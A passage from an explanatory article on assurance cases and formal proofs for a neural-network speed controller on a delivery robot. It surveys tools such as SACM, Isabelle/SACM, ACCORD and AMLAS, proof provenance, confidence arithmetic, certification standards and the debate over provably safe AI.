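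Goal 8 has no evidence, and it fails if someone steps out of a doorway just ahead of the robot. The diagram clearly shows this gap, which is easy to miss in a folder of successful proofs.

### How SACM represents the link

A GSN diagram shows the link between a goal and a solution only as an arrow. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the industry body Object Management Group, represents the link as a separate record. An "asserted evidence" record has an artefact, such as a proof file, as its source and a claim as its target. An "asserted inference" record connects claims to other claims.

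SACM treats these links as assertions, as it does claims. A reviewer can therefore accept that a proof is valid and that a claim matters, but dispute the link between them, for example because the proof covers last month's version of the network. The reviewer can also attach counter-evidence.

Every assertion in SACM has a status, such as "assumed", "needs support", "axiomatic" (it needs no further support) or "defeated" (someone has refuted it). SACM can also record who made an artefact, when, and with which technique. For a proof, an auditor can use these records to find out which version of which tool to run again.

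### Ways of attaching a proof

| Method | What the case contains | What software can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a file | A file name, ideally with a hash (a digital fingerprint) | A missing file, or a changed one if there is a hash |
| Link that a tool re-runs | The file's location and the check to perform | A proof that no longer succeeds |
| Argument generated from the proof | Goals and assumptions taken from the verifier's output | Differences between the argument and a newer proof |
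| Case inside a proof assistant | The argument and the theorems in linked documents | A failed proof, a missing theorem or a link of the wrong type |

A file reference is the easiest to create, and it works with any verifier. But the reader has to open the file, find the right theorem and check that it still holds.

Wei and colleagues automate that check in a tool called ACME. The engineer records the evidence file's location and type. For a proof, ACME sends the file to a server running the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks it again. If the check fails, ACME marks the solution in the diagram. The researchers demonstrated this by planting an error in a proof that the underwater vehicle's controller can never get stuck.

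ACME can also re-run checks on other evidence. One check reads a spreadsheet of failure rates for the parts that power a proximity sensor. Together, the safety-related parts fail 129 times per billion hours, and safety mechanisms miss 8.5 of the dangerous failures. The score is 1 − 8.5/129, or about 93%, which is above the 90% target. If an engineer changes a part and the score falls below 90%, the diagram shows an error the next time someone runs the check.

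The checks themselves can be wrong. One is supposed to inspect transitions t4, t5 and t6 in the controller's design, but the published code looks up t4, t6 and t7. An auditor therefore has to treat each check as part of the trusted base.

AdvoCATE, a toolset from NASA's Ames Research Center, can build part of the argument automatically. In 2012, Denney, Pai and Josef Pohl described doing this for an unmanned aircraft by converting the output of AutoCert, a verifier for flight software, into goals, assumptions and solutions. This makes it harder to leave out an assumption by accident, because AutoCert's output lists the assumptions it used. AdvoCATE can also fold detailed parts of an argument into a single node, which is necessary for large proofs. The robot's certificate would add only two goals, one for readings up to 1 m and one for the rest, but a certificate with a million branches would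 produce an unreadable diagram.

Isabelle/SACM puts the whole case inside Isabelle. The robot's proof would look roughly like this:

```
Claim Speed_Limit
  < f(x) is at most 1.41 for every x from 0 to 2.1. >
Artifact Speed_Proof version <1>
  < Proof of the speed limit: @{thm speed_limit}. >
Evidence Speed_Link
  src <{@{Artifact Speed_Proof}}> tgt <{@{Claim Speed_Limit}}>
  < Formal proof. >
```

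The text `@{thm speed_limit}` refers to a theorem, and Isabelle reports an error if no such theorem exists. If the proof breaks, everything that refers to the theorem shows an error too. But Isabelle doesn't compare the theorem with the English text of the claim, so if someone typed 1.14 instead of 1.41 in the claim, Isabelle would accept it.

### The Tokeneer study

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* tests this method on Tokeneer, the benchmark design for a secure entry system. Tokeneer unlocks a door for someone with a valid card and, if necessary, a matching fingerprint. It has six security requirements:

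| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The door unlocks only for a valid user or a guard | Proved |
| 2. It unlocks automatically only around the user's permitted hours | Not proved |
| 3. An alarm sounds whenever the door is insecure | Proved |
| 4. No audit data disappears without an alarm | Left for later |
| 5. Certain audit records always follow certain others | Left for later |
| 6. Settings and the contents of the floppy disk change only while an administrator is logged on | Proved |

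The researchers translated Tokeneer's formal specification into Isabelle, then proved that 32 operations, such as reading a card or unlocking the door, preserve a set of invariants. One invariant is that whenever the system is ready to admit someone, it has either a valid fingerprint or a valid authorisation. The first requirement follows from these invariants.

The original specification lacked the fingerprint invariant. Tokeneer's developers knew that some invariants were missing, but thought adding them would take a lot of time and give little extra assurance. Better proof automation has since made the work practical.

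A proof of the second requirement could have been meaningless. In the original formalisation, the clock doesn't advance during the step that unlocks the door, so a condition on the time is trivial to preserve. The researchers reported the problem and left the requirement unproved.

Some of the case remains informal. The claim that the first formula correctly expresses the first requirement has the status "assumed", and a reviewer has to support it elsewhere. The sixth requirement shows why that review matters. It concerns whether an administrator is logged on, but its formula states only that nothing changes while the administrator's card is absent. The formula doesn't cover what happens when a card is in the reader but nobody has logged on. Tokeneer may behave correctly then, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

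The proofs also cover the specification, not the program that runs Tokeneer. Other researchers have found defects in that program. A complete case would need further proofs to connect the specification to the detailed design and then to the code.

Isabelle/SACM checks that every reference leads to something that exists and has the right type. For example, it rejects an inference that starts from a file instead of a claim. It doesn't check whether the argument makes sense. In the published case for the first requirement, one inference appears to run backwards. It goes from "Tokeneer satisfies the requirement" to "the formula is verified", although the second claim is supposed to support the first. The tool accepted it because both ends are claims.

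### ACCORD and the review of contracts

In the Tokeneer study, people wrote the specification and the argument. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to produce most of an assurance case for C libraries. Its system, ACCORD, writes a contract for each function and proves it in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.

| Link in the assurance case | How ACCORD supports it |
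|---|---|
| From the C code to the formal version of it | A translation program, which belongs to the trusted base |
| From each function to its contract | Machine-checked proof |
| From the contracts to the permitted sequences of calls | Machine-checked proof |
| From the contracts and sequences to the requirements | Human review |

The third link is needed because a library usually has no main program that shows how to use it. Suppose one function adds an item to a list, and its contract guarantees only that some valid list remains. That contract is easy to prove, but callers can't work out the list's new length from it, so they can't safely call a later function that accepts only lists up to a certain length. ACCORD therefore writes an *interface protocol*, which describes the permitted sequences of calls and what each call must leave in place for the next one. While trying to prove the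 protocol, ACCORD finds contracts that are too weak and strengthens them.

A protocol that permitted no calls would be safe but useless. To rule this out, ACCORD also proves that at least one permitted sequence uses every function. Similarly, the robot's operator removes the last line of her query to check that some readings meet the assumption.

Li and colleagues tried ACCORD on seven cases, ranging from a linked list to modern cryptography. It proved memory safety for all 259 functions, meaning they never read or write outside the memory they are allowed to use. In two cases, it also proved that functions compute the right results, subject to stated assumptions. Verifying the 6,626 lines of C took about 500,000 lines of Rocq.

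Human review took an estimated 0.17 to 8 hours per case, and about 26 hours in total. This is far less time than writing such proofs by hand would take, but the review may not have been thorough. The largest case, an encryption scheme, has 138 functions and took four hours. That is less than two minutes per function, or 16 minutes for each of the 15 functions that outside code can call. A reviewer can read a contract in that time but may not notice what it leaves out. The reviewers were engineers and doctoral students involved in the experiments, so an independent assessor would probably need longer.

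The review found a serious bug in an earlier version of one library. ACCORD's contract required callers to choose an algorithm before supplying random data. The function's own proof didn't need this condition, so the reviewer checked what would happen if someone made the calls in the opposite order. The library accepted the calls and then read past the end of a block of memory. If the assurance case had shown only a successful proof, the assumption could have hidden the bug. This is a good reason to give each assumption its own node and ask why it is there.

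### Assurance designs for AI

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) adapts GSN to learned components. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Its six stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each has an argument pattern that engineers fill in.

A proof belongs in the verification stage, where AMLAS accepts both tests and formal methods. The proof for the robot's network covers every reading from 0 to 2.1 m, regardless of how the developer trained the network, so the data stage is less important. A camera network has no such proof, so its assurance case depends heavily on whether the training and test images represent real streets.

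Markus Borg and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. This shows that engineers can complete the process for a realistic component. However, the evidence about SMIRK's network came from tests, so the study doesn't show how well the patterns work with proofs.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, replaces the diagram with data that software can process each time a developer changes a system. The basic unit is a *Formal Safety Assertion*, which has six parts. For the robot's proof, they could be:

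| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | Speed.NearPerson.Max |
| Description | The highest command when a person is near |
| Metric | Proved upper bound, in m/s |
| Value | 1.41 |
| Evidence | The network file's hash and a link to the certificate |
| Context | Readings from 0 to 2.1 m, exact arithmetic |

The word "formal" describes the structure of the record. The value it holds can come from a proof or a test. In Zhao's example, the value is an image classifier's accuracy under attack.

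Three kinds of rule determine what happens to assertions when a system changes. *Propagation* rules cover a change to one component. Suppose the developer compresses the robot's network and proves that the new version never differs from the old one by more than 0.02 m/s. The value then becomes 1.43, above the 1.41 in Goal 6. Commands would still stay within 1.45 m/s if the operator showed that the program's error is at most 0.02 m/s instead of 0.04. Retraining gives no bound on the difference between the two versions, so the developer would need a new proof. Some changes also alter the property itself. Whether a dataset contains personal information is a yes-or-no fact, but once a developer trains a model on it, Zhao replaces that fact with a measured score for how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data.

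*Aggregation* rules combine several components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, the pair's guaranteed score is only 0.4. Zhao suggests that a conservative rule could give the pair the lower of the two scores, 0.6, but that is too high for a guarantee. Of 100 images, the first model might withstand attacks on 80 and the second on 60, with only 40 in common. On each of the other 60, an attacker could fool one model, and its wrong answer could win if it is the more confident of the two.

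*Dependency* rules make one property depend on others. In Zhao's example, a chatbot that looks up documents counts as "truthful" only if its data are accurate and its search usually finds the right document. A chatbot could meet both conditions and still invent an answer, so an auditor should look at the conditions behind a label such as "truthful" before relying on it.

Zhao built a prototype and tried it in a case study of a document-searching chatbot. The prototype blocked releases that broke a safety policy. This is evidence that the software can enforce a policy automatically, but not that the rules for combining scores are valid.

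Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, uses a language model to draft the argument and a conventional program to decide whether to accept it. The setting is official decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a public benefit. The argument is a graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainties. The program accepts it only if:

1. every claim has evidence or carries the label "assumption", which requires a person's approval;
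2. all evidence comes from authorised sources;
3. the argument includes every required step;
4. no claims contradict each other without the graph showing the conflict; and
5. the record identifies the model, prompt and sources behind each AI-written part, along with any human edits.

If a draft fails, the program explains why, and the model or a person can repair it.

These rules keep out claims with no evidence, but they don't establish that the evidence supports the claim. A model could cite a genuine, authorised payslip for a claim about where someone lives, and the first two rules would accept it. To evaluate the design, Moghaddam shows that the rules hold by construction and works through examples. That is reasonable for an early design, but it doesn't measure how often a language model would cite irrelevant evidence or how often a reviewer would notice.

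### A proof node for the robot

None of these designs specifies everything an auditor would need to check a proof about a neural network. The record below combines their ideas and applies them to Goal 6. Its tool names, version numbers, hashes and dates are invented.

```
proof node: PN-1
supports: Goal 6
claim: f(x) is at most 1.41 for every x from 0 to 2.1

formal statement: for every real x, 0 <= x <= 2.1 -> f(x) <= 1.41
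query file: speed.vnnlib, SHA-256 51c8...e07a
query format: VNN-LIB 2.0
network file: speed.onnx, SHA-256 9f3b...c21d
network format: ONNX, operator set 21
arithmetic: exact

verifier: NetProve 3.2
certificate: speed.cert, SHA-256 d40e...77b2
checker: CertCheck 1.4, SHA-256 08aa...3f19
result: accepted, 2 October 2026

assumptions and their evidence:
  A1 The formula fits the network's contract
     -> review R-12 (Goal 5)
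  A2 The program's commands are within 0.04 m/s of f(x)
     -> rounding calculation C-03, export test T-31 (Goal 4)
  A3 A person within 2 m gives a reading of at most 2.1 m
     -> calibration T-08 (Goal 2)
  A4 The reading is a number, in metres, and never below 0
     -> known-distance test T-09, code review R-07
  A5 The checker accepts only valid certificates
     -> correctness proof P-02
  A6 The verifier and the robot's software read the ONNX file alike
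     -> comparison test T-32

expires if:
  - the network, query or checker file changes
  - the sensor or the code that prepares its readings changes
  - someone finds an error in the checker
  - the policy's 1.5 m/s or 2 m limit changes
  - nobody has reviewed this node by 1 October 2027
```

The certificate is the short one that splits the readings at 1 m. The proof depends on the checker being correct, not the verifier, so the record includes the checker's hash and evidence that the checker works. It also includes the verifier's version so that someone can reproduce the result.

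A4 covers the easily forgotten possibility that the sensor fails and its software returns "not a number". The proof doesn't apply to that value, but the guard would still limit the command.

An auditor can check the node in four steps:

1. Calculate the hashes of the files and compare them with the record.
2. Generate a new query from the formal statement and compare it with the filed one.
3. Run the checker on the network, the query and the certificate.
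4. Follow each assumption to its evidence and judge whether that evidence is good enough.

Software can do the first three steps. The second, which comes from Necula's proof-carrying code, prevents a developer from filing a valid certificate for an easier limit, such as 3 m/s, under a claim of 1.41 m/s. How much confidence the fourth step can justify is a separate question.

### Proof that a program ran

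The proof node shows that f has a property for a whole range of readings. It doesn't show that the robot used f on a particular day. If the robot passes someone too fast, an investigator will want to know which program produced the command. Several techniques provide evidence of this kind:

| Technique | What it can show | What an auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | This output came from this input and these hidden weights | The cryptography and the formal description of the calculation |
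| Signed receipt | This service recorded this decision under these policies | The service and its signing key |
| Attestation | This device loaded this software | The chip, its manufacturer and the signing key |

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, a bank can publish a *commitment* to its credit model, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. It can then prove to a rejected applicant that the score came from that model. The proofs take far more computing than the original calculation. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* producing one for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That may be acceptable for a disputed loan, but it is far too slow for deciding when a robot should brake.

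Signed receipts take far fewer resources to produce than proofs. AgentBound, a framework by Kaul and colleagues, checks an AI agent's actions against three policies, and both the agent and the checking service sign a receipt for each decision. An auditor can use the receipt to repeat the decision, but the receipt doesn't prove that the facts in it are true. If an agent bypasses the service, there is no receipt to inspect. Kaul and colleagues assume that the signing keys stay secret and that every important action passes through the service first.

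*Attestation* relies on hardware. A chip calculates the hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that only the chip holds. The robot's site owner could use this to confirm remotely that the robot loaded the approved program. It wouldn't show that the sensor was clean or that the program was good. The keys can also leak, as in 2018, when researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX security technology.

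Proofs of execution and proofs of properties establish different things, so neither can replace the other. For example, a zero-knowledge proof that a network commanded 2.9 m/s with a person 1 m away would be valid even though the robot broke the rule.

The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If a property proof covers every output of a network, and a proof of execution shows that a command came from that network, then the command has the property. This works only if both proofs concern the same calculation. A zero-knowledge system usually converts the network to whole-number arithmetic, so the property proof has to cover the converted version. The system's commitment to the weights also usually differs from the hash of the ONNX file, so someone has to show that both refer to the same network.

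Attestation is the practical choice for the robot. The operator adds the hash of the compiled program to the evidence for Goal 4, and each time the robot starts, its chip signs the hash of whatever program it loads. If the two hashes differ, the robot stays parked until someone finds out why.

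## Judging what a proof node supports and when it expires

The robot's proof node lets an auditor confirm that a checker accepted a proof about a particular network file. A reviewer still has to decide how far that proof supports the claim that the robot obeys the speed rule. Five questions, asked in this order, cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Does the formal statement express the rule?
2. Can its assumption ever be true?
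3. Is the file in the proof the file on the robot?
4. Who checked the proof?
5. What supports each remaining assumption?

The order saves work. If the statement is wrong, for example, nobody needs to spend a day on the sensor's calibration records.

### Checking the statement

A proof of the wrong statement produces no error message, so the reviewer has to look for mismatches between the formula and the policy. One way is to write down a few situations, judge each by the policy's wording, and only then evaluate the formula on them.

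| Situation | Under the policy | Under "d ≤ 2 → v ≤ 1.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 2 m, robot at 1.5 m/s | Complies | True |
| Person at 2 m, robot at 1.6 m/s | Breach | False |
| Person at 3 m, robot at 2.9 m/s | Complies | True |
| Person at 1 m, robot reversing at 1.6 m/s | Breach | True |

The last row, like the guard, shows that the formula sets no limit on reverse speed. The operator should add one before anyone reuses the statement for another network.

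No proof can replace this step. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones's observation that mathematics can't settle whether a formal specification does anything useful.

### Empty proofs

A proof is *empty* if no reading can satisfy its assumption, since every network then passes. An empty proof often finishes suspiciously fast. The reviewer can test for one as the operator did, by deleting the query's last line and checking that the rest has a solution.

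A proof can pass this test and still cover almost nothing that happens on a street. Suppose the sensor reports millimetres. The assumption x ≤ 2.1 then holds only when someone is within 2.1 mm of the robot. The verifier can find a reading that satisfies it, such as 1, so the proof isn't logically empty. But a person 2 m away gives a reading of 2,000, which the proof doesn't cover. At that reading, f commands about 1,200 m/s, so the robot would drive past people as fast as its motor allowed.

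This kind of failure shows up in the trip logs. If people come close to the robot every day and no logged reading is below 2.1, the assumption doesn't describe the robot.

### Checking the file and the checker

Matching hashes can mislead if the node holds the hash of the ONNX file but the robot runs a compiled program. As a quick test, the reviewer can also feed the robot readings of 0.5, 2 and 5 m, which should produce commands of 0.9, 1.4 and 2.9 m/s. A different command proves that the robot is running something other than f, but the correct commands are weaker evidence because many other functions match f at those three points.

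The fourth question distinguishes a proof from a report of one. A reviewer who has only a log ending in "verified", or a certificate that only the supplier has checked, is relying on someone else's report. She should run the checker on her own machine. For a proof in a proof assistant, she should also look for placeholders, which let an author leave difficult steps unproved. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any placeholder shows up in that list.

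### A valid proof and a broken rule

The fifth question matters most for the robot. Suppose dirt on the sensor makes it read 0.8 m too far. A person stands 2 m away:

1. The reading is 2.8 m.
2. The network commands 0.4 + 2.8 − 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.58 m/s.
3. The drive is accurate to 0.05 m/s, so the wheels turn at between 1.53 and 1.63 m/s.

The robot breaks the rule at every speed in that range. The proof about f remains valid because it covers only readings up to 2.1 m, not 2.8 m. The checker would accept the certificate again that afternoon. The guard doesn't act either, since it receives the same reading. The problem shows up only in assumption A3, that a person within 2 m gives a reading of at most 2.1 m. An auditor who stopped at the checker's result would miss it.

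### What 10,000 trials can support

The operator supports A3 with measurements. Suppose she runs 10,000 random trials and finds no error above 0.1 m. By the 3/n rule, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below about 3 in 10,000.

The claim about the whole robot is therefore uncertain too. With 200 encounters a day, a rate of 0.0003 would mean one bad reading about every 17 days. Most of those would do no harm, because f stays within its limit until the reading for a person at 2 m is about 0.58 m too high. But the operator can't say the system has been proved to obey the rule, only that it obeys the rule if the sensor is accurate, and that the sensor is probably accurate at least 99.97% of the time.

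More trials would slowly improve that figure, but a better proof about f would not. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million clean trials.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and representative. If the operator stood a dummy in 100 places and took 100 readings at each, she may have only about 100 independent trials. The limit is then about 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be with 10,000 independent trials. If she ran the trials only on dry days, the limit doesn't apply to rain, however many trials she ran.

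### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* is a method for judging arguments that mix proofs with evidence. It separates a claim about what was measured from the more useful claim someone wants to draw from it. For example, if a team ran 10,000 trials and saw no sensor error above 0.1 m, it would need further justification to conclude that the sensor is accurate to 0.1 m on its streets.

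Their example is from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force found that returning planes had more bullet holes in the fuselage than in the engines. The engines needed the armour, not the fuselage as the count suggested, because planes hit in the engines had not come back. A robot that uploads its logs only after a normal trip would mislead its operator in the same way.

The method tests the argument as a whole in two stages:

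- It is *valid* if its parts connect properly. There must be a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence, a declared assumption, a reference to a separate argument, or an accepted doubt.
- It is *sound* if it is valid and people judge that every step is justified. The smaller claims must imply the larger one, since a step that merely suggests its conclusion may hide a missing claim.

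The robot's case fails the first stage because there is still no evidence for Goal 8, that the command changes slowly enough for the drive to follow. The operator could cap the speed near doorways, where people may step out just ahead, or change the policy to allow time for braking. Until she does either, the proof node is a good part of an argument that is still incomplete.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

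A *defeater* is a recorded objection attached to a particular part of the case. Suppose a reviewer attaches "all the trials took place in dry weather" to the claim about the sensor. That claim immediately counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the robot obeys the rule. The operator then investigates:

| Finding | Status of the defeater | Effect on the case |
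|---|---|---|
| Wet trials show the same accuracy | Refuted | The claim about the sensor recovers its support |
| Wet trials show large errors | Sustained | The operator must change the robot or the case, for instance by keeping the robot indoors when it rains |
| Errors occur but are rare and harmless | Accepted as a residual doubt | The claim stands, with a written reason for accepting the risk |

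A sustained defeater makes a claim unsupported, but the claim may still be true. The sensor, for example, might be accurate in rain for reasons the trials missed. Similarly, if a smaller claim is false, the larger claim it supports may still be true for another reason, so Bloomfield and Rushby's software marks the larger claim as unsupported rather than false.

They sort residual doubts by risk, meaning likelihood combined with the worst consequence. A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern, so the developer has to remove or reduce it. A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many of them could add up. In their example, people manually review warnings that an analysis tool couldn't settle, and ten such warnings might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Minor doubts are *manageable* if their combined risk stays below the threshold, and *negligible* doubts are too trivial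 to matter even together.

Keeping refuted defeaters on file is useful too. The next reviewer will probably think of rain as well, and can read the answer.

### Why confidence is not one number

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement is enough, though an inspector might reasonably ask for a single percentage. The arithmetic supports their argument.

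Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in the sensor's contract, 99% in the network's, 97% in the drive's and 98% that the three contracts together imply the rule. Multiplying these gives about 89%. Adding up the doubts (5 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 11%) and subtracting the total from 100% also gives 89%. If the operator deletes the drive's contract from the argument, the product rises to 92%, although the argument has become worse. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this defect themselves, so they calculate a number only for an argument that people have already judged sound. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend these two formulas for general use, because they have developed more precise ones.

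Other formulas have similar problems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the proposals' own examples and got implausible results from all 12.

A percentage also hides how much the evidence contributed. One measure of that contribution, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

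log(P(C | E) / P(C))

where P(C) is the reviewer's confidence in a claim before seeing the evidence and P(C | E) is her confidence afterwards. If the sensor trials raise it from 50% to 90%, the result is 0.26 with logarithms to base 10, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. If she was already at 89%, the result is about 0.005. She ends up 90% confident both times, but in the second case the trials taught her almost nothing. By the same reasoning, evidence of a new kind usually adds more than another batch of the same trials.

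An assurance case sets out reasons why a system is safe, and those reasons have to come from the system's design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built with machine learning may lack a design that provides any. One remedy they mention is to put the learned component where the system needs little or no trust in it, as the robot's guard allows.

### When a proof node expires

A theorem about f stays true, but it may stop being relevant to the robot.

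| Change | What lapses | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The claim about the network | Proves the property for the new file |
| New preprocessing | The assumptions about readings | Repeats the known-distance test and the calibration |
| New chip or compiler | The link between f and the running program | Repeats the 18-minute exhaustive test |
| New policy or law | The link between the formula and the rule | Rewrites the formula and checks whether the old proof covers it |

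Hashes can reveal changes to the network, the preprocessing code and the compiled program. But a new law doesn't change any files on the robot, so the node needs a named person who monitors the rules and reviews the node when they change.

A proof can still be sufficient after its rule changes. If the operator reduced the distance from 2 m to 1.5 m, the old proof would still cover all the relevant readings. If she increased it to 2.5 m, readings up to 2.6 m would matter. At 2.6 m the network commands 1.46 m/s, just over the 1.45 m/s that its contract allows, so she would need a different network or a guard that covers the wider range. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but a formula that expresses one of them may not need to change.

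A node can also expire even if nobody has changed anything. Sensors wear out, and a street that had few cyclists during the trials may have many two years later. The statistical evidence then no longer describes the setting, although every hash still matches. This is why a node has a fixed review date.

### Reusing a proof after a small change

Starting again after every change is expensive for a large network, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse earlier work. Suppose retraining turns the robot's network into

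f₂(x) = 0.405 + r(x) − 1.02·r(x − 1) + 0.6·r(x − 2.5)

The old certificate doesn't apply because the numbers have changed, but its plan of splitting the readings at 1 m still works. Below 1 m, the command is at most 0.405 + 1 = 1.405. Above 1 m, it is 1.425 − 0.02x, which is also at most 1.405. The limit in Goal 6 is 1.41, so the new network passes without a search for a new plan.

IVAN, a tool that Shubham Ugare and colleagues published in 2023, reuses earlier proofs in verifiers that use branch and bound. It saves the tree of splits from the first proof, drops splits that helped little, and starts from the remaining tree when the network changes. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on difficult image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. This speedup is useful, but it won't make a network verifiable if the first proof was impossible.

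*Differential verification* bounds the difference between two networks directly. ReluDiff, by Brandon Paulsen and colleagues (2020), was an early tool for this. For the robot, f₂ is never more than 0.005 m/s above f. Adding that to the filed limit of 1.41 gives 1.415, which is safe but slightly too high for Goal 6. Reusing the split gives a better result here, but a difference bound may be easier to calculate when the two networks are nearly identical.

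An assumption can also change. In 2020, Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan described conditions under which a proof carries over to a wider range of inputs, one based on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the sensor's error limit grows from 0.1 to 0.12 m, so that readings up to 2.12 m matter. The robot's command rises by at most 1 m/s per metre, so it can't exceed 1.41 + 0.02 = 1.43 m/s in the new range. The command still meets the contract if the program's own error is at most 0.02 m/s, and rounding contributes far less than that.

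Each of these methods produces a new claim about a new file or range. The operator should file that claim as a new node rather than edit the old one, because an investigator may later need to know which proof applied on a given day.

### What certifiers accept

Aviation has the clearest rules. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software guideline DO-178C, lets a developer use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, the notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify every assumption. The developer must still run some tests on the real hardware. US and European regulators recognise the supplement. Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests for some A380 software before DO-333 existed.

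DO-333 fits conventional software much better than it fits neural networks. DO-178C expects a developer to trace each part of the code to a requirement, and nobody can trace an individual weight to one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore working on *learning assurance*, a process for showing that a developer has controlled errors in the data, the training and the trained model. Its non-binding guidance of March 2024 covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and describes formal methods as a promising way to verify a trained model's robustness. EASA and Collins Aerospace also studied the use of formal methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards rules that applicants could be certified against.

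ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps developers choose a property, define the range of inputs and report the result. It doesn't set a pass mark, so a reviewer who reads that a proof "follows ISO/IEC 24029-2" learns about the method but little about whether the network is safe.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, but only after the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't carry that presumption by itself. The European standards bodies have been slow to finish the harmonised standards. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public enquiry only in October 2025.

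In each of these schemes, an accepted proof is one item of evidence, not an approval, and the developer has to justify the proof's assumptions separately.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is more capable than people, since no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. They imagine chips that run only programs with a safety proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones that won't operate without one. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls for a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much like the ban on selling drugs without them.

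*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within the model. The robot's case has the same structure on a much smaller scale.

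Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes both proposals in detail. His main objection is that proofs concern symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified its internal design, but that proof didn't cover the landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

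Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is vague, but a proof can rely on it if the temperature does stay below 50. The robot's model could likewise allow for an unseen person behind every doorway. It would then include the surprises that defeat Goal 8, and the robot could satisfy the rule in that model by slowing down before every doorway.

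This approach makes the robot slower, and for harder problems it may remove the whole benefit. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, one commenter who had attended the drafting workshop for *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". Another asks how anyone would model human psychology, which would be needed to prove that an AI system can't manipulate people. Ammann's argument is convincing for doorways, where an engineer can list what might happen and bound it, but nobody in the exchange offers a comparable model of a person's mind.

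DNA synthesis is a useful test case because the two sides seem to have different proofs in mind. Dickson argues that a proof of harmlessness would require simulating a virus inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark never proposed such a simulation. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can make nothing else. That is much easier to prove, and close to what engineers can already prove about software, although someone still has to protect the machine from physical tampering. Omohundro's answer doesn't defend the more ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which would bound the risk of harm from any given sequence.

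They also disagree about what a guarantee means. Dickson takes the proposals to promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British research programme described below, replies that the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm. He is right about that paper, though Tegmark and Omohundro's paper uses more absolute language. A probability also has to be based on evidence. The one for the robot's sensor came from 10,000 trials, but nobody can run that many representative trials of a catastrophe.

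Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of her. This is the reviewer's third question on a larger scale. Hashes and attestation let her check this fairly well for a robot that its operator owns, but much less well for a chatbot on a company's servers.

He also doubted that AI would help much before it was too late. He accepted that it would get better at finding proofs, but expected modelling and specification to remain the obstacle. Both predictions have since proved right, at least for software. AI has written proofs such as the one for Signal's encryption, but people still had to review every specification.

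In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software, but denies that they can replace other work on AI safety.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, founded the programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only actions with a safety guarantee. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

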